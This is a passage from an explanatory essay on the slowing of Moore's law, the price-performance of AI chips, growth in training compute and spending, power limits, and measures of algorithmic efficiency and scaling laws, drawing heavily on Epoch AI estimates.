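Cost was the last of the four quantities to depart from the trend. Manufacturers make chips on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cut them apart. Doubling transistor density halves the cost per transistor if the wafer price stays the same. But finer patterns require more processing steps and more expensive machines, so the wafer price has risen too.

Estimates differ on how much each new generation of chips still lowers costs. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann calculated in *AI Chips* (2020) that the price of making one fixed design fell by about half between the 28-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2011, and the 7-nanometre generation of 2018, and did not fall at all in the next one. At a chip conference in 2023, Milind Shah of Google showed the cost per transistor as roughly flat since 28 nanometres. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because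 manufacturers keep their costs secret, but both estimates fall far short of the halving every two years that Moore's law once brought.

The Next Platform (2025) reports that scientific supercomputers fell behind the Moore's law curve many years ago and that catching up would take an enormous investment. Buyers with fixed budgets notice this slowdown most.

### Real chips against the two-year line

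The 4004 had 2,300 transistors. Doubling that count every two years gives 27 doublings by 2025, or about 309 billion transistors (2,300 × 2<sup>27</sup>). According to *The Law That Ate The World* (2026), Apple's M3 Ultra has 184 billion and the B200, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2024, has 208 billion. The projection for 2024 is 218 billion, so the B200 is within 5% of that projection 53 years after the 4004.

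Much of the match comes from larger chips. The B200 is two pieces of silicon joined together, each about as large as a chip-making machine can print. Their combined area is around 1,600 square millimetres, compared with about 12 for the 4004. Transistors per square millimetre rose from about 190 to about 130 million, which is 19.4 doublings, or one every 2.7 years. This is consistent with Moore's trend, which included larger chips, but it means that part of the recent growth in transistor counts comes from using more silicon, which costs more.

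Record-setting chips are also a poor guide to ordinary ones. Koomey's *What's next for computing?* (2026) presents first results from a processor database that his firm has built with researchers at MIT. For each year from 1975 to 2025, he took the geometric mean of the transistor counts of central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in computers, and compared the trend with a doubling every two years. A geometric mean keeps one giant chip from dominating a year's figure. He concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

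This seems to conflict with the average doubling time of 2.03 years that Our World in Data's figures imply for 1971 to 2021. The two series probably differ because they include different chips. Our World in Data's 58.2 billion for 2021 matches the count that the chip maker AMD gives for its MI250X, an accelerator for AI and scientific computing made of two pieces of silicon. Measuring growth from the 4004 to that chip means comparing a small general-purpose processor with one of the largest specialised products of its day. An average over fifty years can also hide a slowdown in the later years.

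The slowdown is clearest in the newest manufacturing generations. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, began volume production of its 3-nanometre generation in late 2022 and of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025. It advertises the newer generation as about 1.15 times as dense as the older one for a typical mix of circuits. At 15% every three years, density would take 15 years to double. Memory cells, which fill much of a modern chip, have hardly shrunk since the 5-nanometre generation. Energy efficiency is improving faster than density, with TSMC promising 25–30% less power at the same speed.

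### The roadmap to 2038

The names of chip generations no longer describe any dimension of the chip. On a "2-nanometre" chip, the gates of neighbouring transistors are 48 nanometres apart, centre to centre. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* gives the real dimensions in the 2026 roadmap of imec, a Belgian research institute that develops chip technology with the major manufacturers. Between the 2-nanometre generation and one called A3, or "0.3 nanometres", the gate spacing shrinks from 48 to 39 nanometres. The height of a standard cell, the small block of transistors from which designers build circuits, shrinks from about 132 to 50 nanometres.

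Multiplying spacing by height gives a rough measure of area, which falls by a factor of about 3.2. imec expects A3 in 2038, about 13 years after the 2-nanometre generation, so density on the roadmap doubles every seven or eight years. Doubling every two years would make chips about 90 times as dense over the same period.

Gate spacing almost stops shrinking around 2030. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, explains that later gains will depend on shorter cells, new transistor structures and better ways of combining chips. The main new structure is the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), which stacks the two types of transistor that chips use in pairs instead of placing them side by side.

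In mid-2026 imec expected stacked transistors called CFETs around 2033, but by November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, was saying 2036, according to *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. IBM has shown a stacked design that it says could reach production in five years at the earliest, and TSMC has built a test circuit of about a thousand stacked transistors, but no company has announced a date for mass production. A coarser kind of stacking is already on sale, according to the same article. Huawei folds whole blocks of circuitry over one another in a phone chip, which raised the chip's density by 53.5%.

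### Physical limits

The size of atoms limits how small transistors can get. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, about the width of three silicon atoms. This figure is a physical measurement, not the name of a chip generation, and the transistors in today's chips are still well above it. Leakage and cost may stop the shrinking earlier.

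In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. Adding two 16-bit numbers on a 28-nanometre chip used about ten million times that much energy. An addition erases many bits, so the gap per erased bit is smaller, but it is still very large.

Chips of the present kind cannot close most of the gap between their energy use and the theoretical minimum. A transistor that switched with barely the minimum energy would flip at random from heat alone, and charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu accounted for both in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). Their central estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> four-bit operations per joule, with wide uncertainty. Nvidia's B300, a 2025 chip,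 has a peak of 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> such operations a second and a rated power of 1,100 watts, which works out to about 1.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> per joule, or about 370 times below the estimated ceiling.

A factor of 370 is between eight and nine doublings. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT found that the 16-bit performance per watt of Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.57 years between 2007 and 2025. At that pace, chips would reach the estimated ceiling in about 13 years. Going further would take a different kind of hardware, such as circuits that avoid erasing information.

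### The price of AI computing

AI developers care less about transistors than about how much computation a dollar buys. Most use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia and others first designed for video games and that carry out thousands of calculations at once.

Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides it by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The series covers only twelve quarters, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. The average depends so heavily on this one change of product that it is a weak basis for a long forecast.

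Longer series show somewhat slower growth.

| Study | Chips | Period | Measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 470 GPU models | 2006–2021 | operations per second per dollar | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit operations per dollar | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit operations per dollar | 2.0 years |
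| Epoch AI | AI chips, weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | bit-operations per dollar | 1.7 years |

Prices reflect profit margins as well as technology. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip offered about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI bases the cost of Google's chips on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and the cost of Nvidia's on what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. If competition forced Nvidia to lower its prices, performance per dollar would jump without any improvement in the chips.

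Peak performance also overstates what a chip achieves in use, because the chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of 16-bit calculations on Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the speed at which the chips can read from memory doubled only every 3.4 years. More and more programs therefore leave part of the chip idle until data arrives.

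### How much comes from transistors

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has twice broken down the growth in the speed of a single Nvidia GPU, first in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) and again in a lecture for the National University of Singapore's *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Both breakdowns start from a 2012 chip.

| Source of the gain | Over 10 years (2023 talk) | Over 12 years (2026 page) |
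|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| Two pieces of silicon per GPU | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

The largest gain came from using fewer binary digits for each number. Scientific work often needs 32 or 64, but an AI model tolerates rounding errors well and can work with 16, 8 or even 4. Multiplying two numbers means combining every digit of one with every digit of the other, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter.

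Dally's second-largest factor comes from reducing overhead. In his example, a chip used 30 units of energy to fetch and decode an instruction, and only 1.5 units to do the arithmetic. Nvidia's engineers introduced instructions that multiply blocks of numbers at once, using specialised circuits called tensor cores. The overhead fell from 20 times the energy of the arithmetic to about 11% of it.

By this count, manufacturing contributed a factor of only 3 to the 5,000-fold growth, or about 13% on a logarithmic scale. The figure is low partly because Dally measures manufacturing by energy efficiency, which leaves out the room that denser chips provided for more arithmetic circuits. The 2012 chip had about 7 billion transistors and the latest has 208 billion, a factor of about 29, and on that measure transistors account for about 40% of the growth. The gains from more transistors and better design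 multiply each other, so no single division of the growth between them is correct. On either measure, specialised design and shorter numbers account for more than half of the growth.

Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year excludes most of the gain from using shorter numbers. Epoch AI counts bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. A developer who also moves to shorter numbers gains more than 49% a year. Nvidia's favourite measure, "Huang's law", errs in the opposite direction by comparing 16-bit performance in 2016 with 4-bit performance in 2024, which gives a thousandfold gain in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this implies growth of 138% a year, about twice the rate they find when they hold the length of the numbers fixed.

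These sources of growth will run out, much as Moore's "cleverness" did in 1975. Numbers already down to 4 digits can be shortened by half only twice more, so shorter numbers cannot provide another factor of 32. Eliminating the remaining 11% overhead would save only about a tenth of the energy. Dally still sees room for improvement, for example in number formats that lose less accuracy for a given length.

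Plain 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores shows roughly how much GPUs have improved without these gains. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H200 of 2024 performs 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> of these operations a second and its Blackwell Ultra of 2025 performs 8 × 10<sup>13</sup>, about a fifth more, even though the newer chip has two pieces of silicon. Nvidia is choosing to use its transistors for other kinds of arithmetic, so the increase understates how much it could improve 32-bit performance.

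Koomey thinks further improvements are possible both at the top of the computing stack (software, algorithms and processor design) and from smaller switches, though achieving them will require changes in technology, organisation and business models. For the top of the stack, he cites *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020) by Charles Leiserson and colleagues, which rewrote a simple program for multiplying two large tables of numbers so that it ran about 60,000 times faster on the same computer. AI developers already use highly tuned code for this operation, so they have far less to gain than the example suggests.

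### Two centuries of cheaper computing

Computing was getting cheaper long before the first chip. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), William Nordhaus estimated the cost of a standard calculation from the nineteenth century onward, covering clerks working by hand, mechanical calculators, relay and vacuum-tube machines, and transistor computers. To compare them, he expressed the speed of each in terms of a common mix of basic operations and divided that by its running cost, including the operator's wages.

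Over the whole period, performance improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion (41 to 46 doublings), depending on the measure. Nearly all of the improvement came after about 1940, since earlier calculating machines had brought only modest gains. The computation a dollar bought then grew by roughly 50% a year for decades. That rate is close to Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since 2023, though the two studies measure performance very differently.

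The fast decline in price therefore started about two decades before Moore's article and continued through several changes of technology. This weakens the argument that the price of computing must stop falling once transistors stop shrinking. But engineers already had vacuum tubes when relays reached their limits, and transistors when tubes did, whereas no successor to the silicon transistor is at a similar stage today.

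### What kept the trend going

Moore's law has lasted partly because the industry tried to make it come true. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore first meant his prediction to interest customers in Fairchild's more complex chips, and it later became a guiding principle for the industry. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, design software and factories, which come from many companies. None of them can sell its part if the others are not ready. From the 1990s until 2016, the industry published joint roadmaps that listed the dimensions each generation should reach and when. Companies set their research budgets to meet those dates because they expected to lose customers to competitors if they fell behind.

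A shared timetable helps to explain why transistor density rose so regularly. It discouraged companies from falling behind and gave them little reason to run far ahead of their suppliers. The two-year rhythm was therefore partly a choice, so its steadiness is weaker evidence of an underlying law than it looks. Physical limits still applied, and clock speeds stopped rising even though manufacturers wanted faster speeds as much as they wanted more transistors.

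Keeping to the timetable also became steadily harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the combined research spending of the main chip companies and their equipment suppliers by the wages of skilled workers to get an equivalent number of researchers. By 2014, doubling chip density in two years took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of transistors grew at a roughly constant 35% a year throughout, so each researcher's contribution to that growth fell by almost 7% a year.

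The exact increase in research effort depends on which spending counts, because chip companies also pay researchers to design products unrelated to density. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of two or three, the increase is still very large. The straight line on the transistor chart depended on research effort that was itself growing exponentially, doubling about every ten years. Another 18-fold increase would bring it to more than 300 times its level in the early 1970s.

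## Why computing for AI has outgrown Moore's law

For decades AI researchers trained their programs on whatever computers they had, and training compute rose at about the pace of Moore's law. Since about 2010 developers have also spent more on each model, buying more chips and running them for longer, so training compute has grown faster. The increase in spending matters for forecasting because spending on AI can grow faster than the world economy only for a limited time.

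### Estimates of training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the first widely cited estimate, found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, while doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

OpenAI's researchers estimated the computing used in a training run in two ways. If a paper described the model in enough detail, they counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips probably achieved, usually a third. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations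 a second. At a third of peak speed, that is about 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, and counting the operations directly gives 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup>. The researchers aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough when the total growth is 300,000-fold.

Better chips explained only part of this growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most of the results in its sample from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and over the next two years large runs used 10 to 100. OpenAI later added older programs, the earliest from 1959, whose training compute had doubled about every two years.

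Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated OpenAI's analysis with 123 systems instead of about 15. They found that training computation doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010 and about every six months after that. OpenAI's rate was much faster because it included a one-time jump in late 2015, when large companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times as much computation as other models of the time. The first of these was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and OpenAI had drawn a single line from AlexNet to AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues fitted the very large models separately and got a doubling time of about ten months, though from only 16 systems.

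Another analyst, Lyzhov, later drew the opposite conclusion from the same program, AlphaGo Zero: growth seemed to have stalled. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero out of its trend for frontier models because most of the program's training compute went into simulating games.

The computing used in the largest training runs has grown more slowly than OpenAI's rate of one doubling every 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2017. At OpenAI's rate, the largest run would have reached 2.6 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP by July 2025, when the AI company xAI released Grok 4. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 50,000 times less. The actual doubling time between the two models was about eight months.

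Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Among the five largest models, training compute has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, while transistor counts would have risen about tenfold if they had doubled every two years, as Moore's law predicts. Recent estimates are less certain because leading developers no longer publish details of their training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025, so a recent change of pace might not show up yet.

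### The world's supply of AI chips

Epoch AI also uses sales of AI chips to estimate how much computing capacity the world is adding. Its *AI Chip Sales* expresses the total in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. The estimate, which Emberson describes in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, came from a trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a slower rate for sales since 2024, with a doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold growth a year. The earlier trend included 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch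 AI sees some sign that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training compute has therefore been growing about twice as fast each year as the supply of new AI computing capacity. This is possible because runs have become longer and a single run uses a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, estimated that share at about 2.5% while the run is under way. If runs stopped getting longer and the two growth rates stayed at fivefold and 2.5-fold a year, the share would double every year. The largest run would need 20% of the world's AI chips after three years and all of them after just over five.

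### How much comes from better chips

Training compute is the product of several factors, so researchers use logarithms to divide its growth among them. The logarithm of compute's growth multiple is the sum of the logarithms of the factors' growth multiples, and each factor's share of that sum is its share of the growth.

For example, if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and price-performance grows 1.4-fold, better and cheaper chips account for 22% of the growth on a logarithmic scale (log 1.4 / log 4.5 = 0.146/0.653). The other 78% comes from the developer's spending, which grows 3.2-fold a year (4.5/1.4). At these rates, training compute rises a hundredfold in about three years, with better and cheaper chips contributing a factor of 2.8 and higher spending a factor of 36.

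Epoch AI's latest figures give a similar result. Training compute is growing fivefold and price-performance 1.49-fold, so chips account for 25% of the growth. Denser transistors explain less than half of the improvement in AI chips, so Moore's law in the strict sense probably accounts for only about a tenth of the growth in training compute.

Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 by physical cause.

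| Source of growth | Growth per year | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 0.149 | 27% |
| More chips per run | 1.69× | 0.228 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 0.185 | 33% |
| All three | 3.65× | 0.562 | 100% |

The product, 3.65, is lower than Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.17 because the number of chips or the length of the run is unknown for many models. Developers may also be using their chips about 10% more fully each year, but Epoch AI has data on this for only 22 models and leaves it out.

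Better chips seem to matter more in data on whole machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold. By that count, better chips account for half of the growth. But a chip can be faster partly because it is larger and costs more. Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as its P100 of 2016 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose only about 37-fold. On a logarithmic scale, almost a third of the improvement in speed came from paying more for each chip. Performance per dollar is the better measure for judging how long the growth can last, since it separates technical progress from spending.

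### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

The training time of frontier language models has grown about 40% a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A longer run needs no extra chips, but it commits the developer to the hardware and methods available when it begins, while a competitor who starts later can use better ones.

Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold. Each year of waiting then makes a developer's budget about 4.05 times as productive. For a run that lasts L years and has to finish on a fixed date, the result is proportional to

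L × 4.05<sup>−L</sup>

The first factor is the time spent training, and the second is the penalty for starting early. Their product is largest when L is 1/ln(4.05), or 0.71 years (8.6 months). An 18-month run that finished on the same day would achieve about 30% less, despite using its chips for twice as long.

Epoch AI estimates that the best length for a training run is 6 to 14 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers can avoid part of the penalty for long runs by adding new chips during a run. If training time stops growing and nothing else makes up for it, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers would have to buy even more chips to keep up the old pace.

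### Capital spending

Money hardly seemed to be a constraint when OpenAI published its estimate in 2018. The largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and OpenAI noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI alone to approach $1 trillion that year, almost 1% of world output.

A few companies pay for much of this. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The 2026 plans listed in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) add up to as much as $740 billion, about 0.6% of world output. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI.

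The companies have paid for most of the expansion from their own profits, but they are reaching the limit of what those can cover. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then require borrowing or outside investors. In August, an Epoch AI case study of the AI developer Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

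The size of the world economy sets a firmer limit. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year. If AI investment started at 1% of world output and grew at that rate while the world economy grew by 3% a year, it would pass 10% of output in about five years and reach a quarter in between six and seven. A quarter of output is roughly what the world now invests in everything, including housing, roads and factories.

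Leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's data-centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and its computing power grew about fourfold a year. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing probably used less than half. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with a combined 20% share and quadruple their computing every year while the world's capacity triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

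After that, the leading developers can grow only as fast as total supply. Fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. The trend in training compute is weak evidence for explosive growth in the 2030s, because it could last that long only if much faster economic growth had already begun.

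Slower growth in spending would not stop progress. A company that spent the same amount every year would still add chips to its stock, and each new generation would provide more computation per dollar. But the computing capacity it bought each year would grow by only about 30–50%, the rate at which price-performance improves, instead of several-fold.

### Power, chips and other physical limits

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run technically possible by 2030, considering each constraint separately.

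| Constraint | Largest run it would allow by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |
| Power across a network of US data centres | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP |

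The last row reflects the fact that a model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. Larger batches shorten training only up to a point.

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would be possible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chip production. That is about 400 times the computation used to train Grok 4. If training computation grew fivefold a year from July 2025, developers would reach that level in the spring of 2029.

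The power requirement grows much more slowly than the computation. Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of up to 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes a higher projection from Epoch AI, in which the leading machine of June 2030 has 2 million chips, costs $200 billion and needs 9 gigawatts.

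Developers have made some progress towards those figures. The largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt, and companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would rise from one gigawatt to eight in two and a half years. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, which reduces its dependence on any one local grid but requires very fast connections between the sites.

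Total electricity supply is growing more slowly. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. AI's share of the increase averages about 43 gigawatts worldwide. A single 6-gigawatt training run would use about a seventh of that while it lasted, and developers also need power for experiments and for serving customers. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are holding back growth.

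Doubling by 2030 means growing about 15% a year, while Epoch AI expects the power needs of frontier AI to grow 2.1-fold a year. As with chips, the largest developers' power use can grow faster than the total only until it makes up much of that total. Epoch AI still concluded that existing trends could continue to 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and supply shortages among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

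### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much computation old and new methods need to reach the same target, such as a test score or a level of pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts unseen text). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training computation needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

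The rate varies with the target. In early measurements, OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 17 months for one standard of image recognition. In translation, a new design called the Transformer beat an older system's results three years later with 61 times less computation. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* points out that a narrow target can also exaggerate progress, because researchers may find tricks that help with only one test.

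In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is close to the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues use to calculate effective compute.

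Such estimates imply a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to individual improvements. They removed well-known ones from small models and measured how much efficiency each had added. Together, these explained less than a tenfold gain, and improvements they had not tested seemed to add less than another factor of ten.

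Much of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer. Most earlier language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several scales and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with training compute. By extrapolating this pattern to large runs and adding estimates from other studies, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the Transformer.

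Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as the old one in a small run, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in training compute. In a run a million times larger, it would be 640 times as efficient. The same invention would therefore bring far more progress to a developer with a giant data centre than to one with little computing power. An efficiency gain means little without the scale at which it was measured.

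### Better data or better models

Algorithmic efficiency usually includes improvements in both training data and models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the two by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages linked on Reddit, to much larger collections drawn from the whole web and filtered by software to select the most useful pages.

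They then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because pretraining loss is not a fair comparison between models trained on different texts. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

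The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. A simple sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a new recipe helped about as much with old text as with new. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives a gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is slower than the usual estimate of threefold a year, but the two don't necessarily conflict. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the experiment leaves out the invention that contributed most in Gundlach and colleagues' study.

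Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models hardly mattered. Their largest runs used 50 million times less computation than Grok 4, and many inventions make huge runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable or within memory limits. Experiments with small models don't measure that benefit. Careful selection of data may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from a great deal of mediocre text. If developers select too strictly, a large model has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times, which gives worse results than training on a bigger, messier collection.

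The experiment also covers only public methods and only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out leading companies' private methods and the later stages of training, which have contributed many of the recent gains. If data is the main source of progress in pretraining, a shortage of new text could slow that progress. Developers already add AI-written text to their training data, but Patel and Han did not test how well this works. They also mention AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up the search for better data, because the search consists largely of trying different collections and measuring the results.

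### When effective compute is a valid measure

Forecasters calculate effective compute by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. This works well if the gain is the same at every scale. If the gain changes with scale, they have to use the gain for a run of the relevant size. Multiplying Grok 4's training compute by Patel and Han's factor of 44 would be justified only with evidence that the factor holds in runs 50 million times larger.

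The separate gains must also apply to the same measure of performance and must not overlap. Training with 8-bit numbers makes chips faster, but it works only because researchers have learned to keep the rounding errors small. A forecaster who counts this speedup under both hardware and algorithms overstates progress. Patel and Han's data and model gains meet these conditions fairly well at small scale, since neither depended much on the other.

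Projections also assume that each growth rate would continue if the others changed, which is doubtful for algorithms and computing power. Epoch AI notes that in fields such as chess programs, algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as hardware. This would be a strange coincidence if algorithms came from theory alone, but is easier to explain if faster computers let researchers run more experiments and use methods that work only at large scale. In that case, a slowdown in chip purchases would also slow the improvement of algorithms, and a forecast that lowered only the growth rate of chip purchases would be too high.

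Modest differences in the efficiency estimate have large effects over time. Replacing the factor of 3 in Genewein and colleagues' calculation with Patel and Han's 1.9 lowers the growth of effective compute from 11.25-fold to about 7.1-fold a year. After ten years, effective compute is about 100 times smaller than under the original estimate.

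## How AI performance has risen, and what the measures miss

Effective compute describes what goes into a model. Researchers measure the resulting performance mainly by how well the model predicts text, how long a task it can complete, and its combined score on many benchmarks. All three measures have improved quickly, but progress on them sped up at different times, and none of them directly measures useful work.

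### Scaling laws

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate pretraining loss, the error in a model's predictions of unseen text. A researcher gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of this number over every token in the test text. A token the model gave a 90% chance contributes 0.11, and one it gave a 1% chance contributes 4.6.

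In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls smoothly, along a power law, as developers add computation, training text or parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The podcast CoRecursive uses their charts to explain why buying more chips worked so well. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the effects of model size and training text into one formula:

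L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text.
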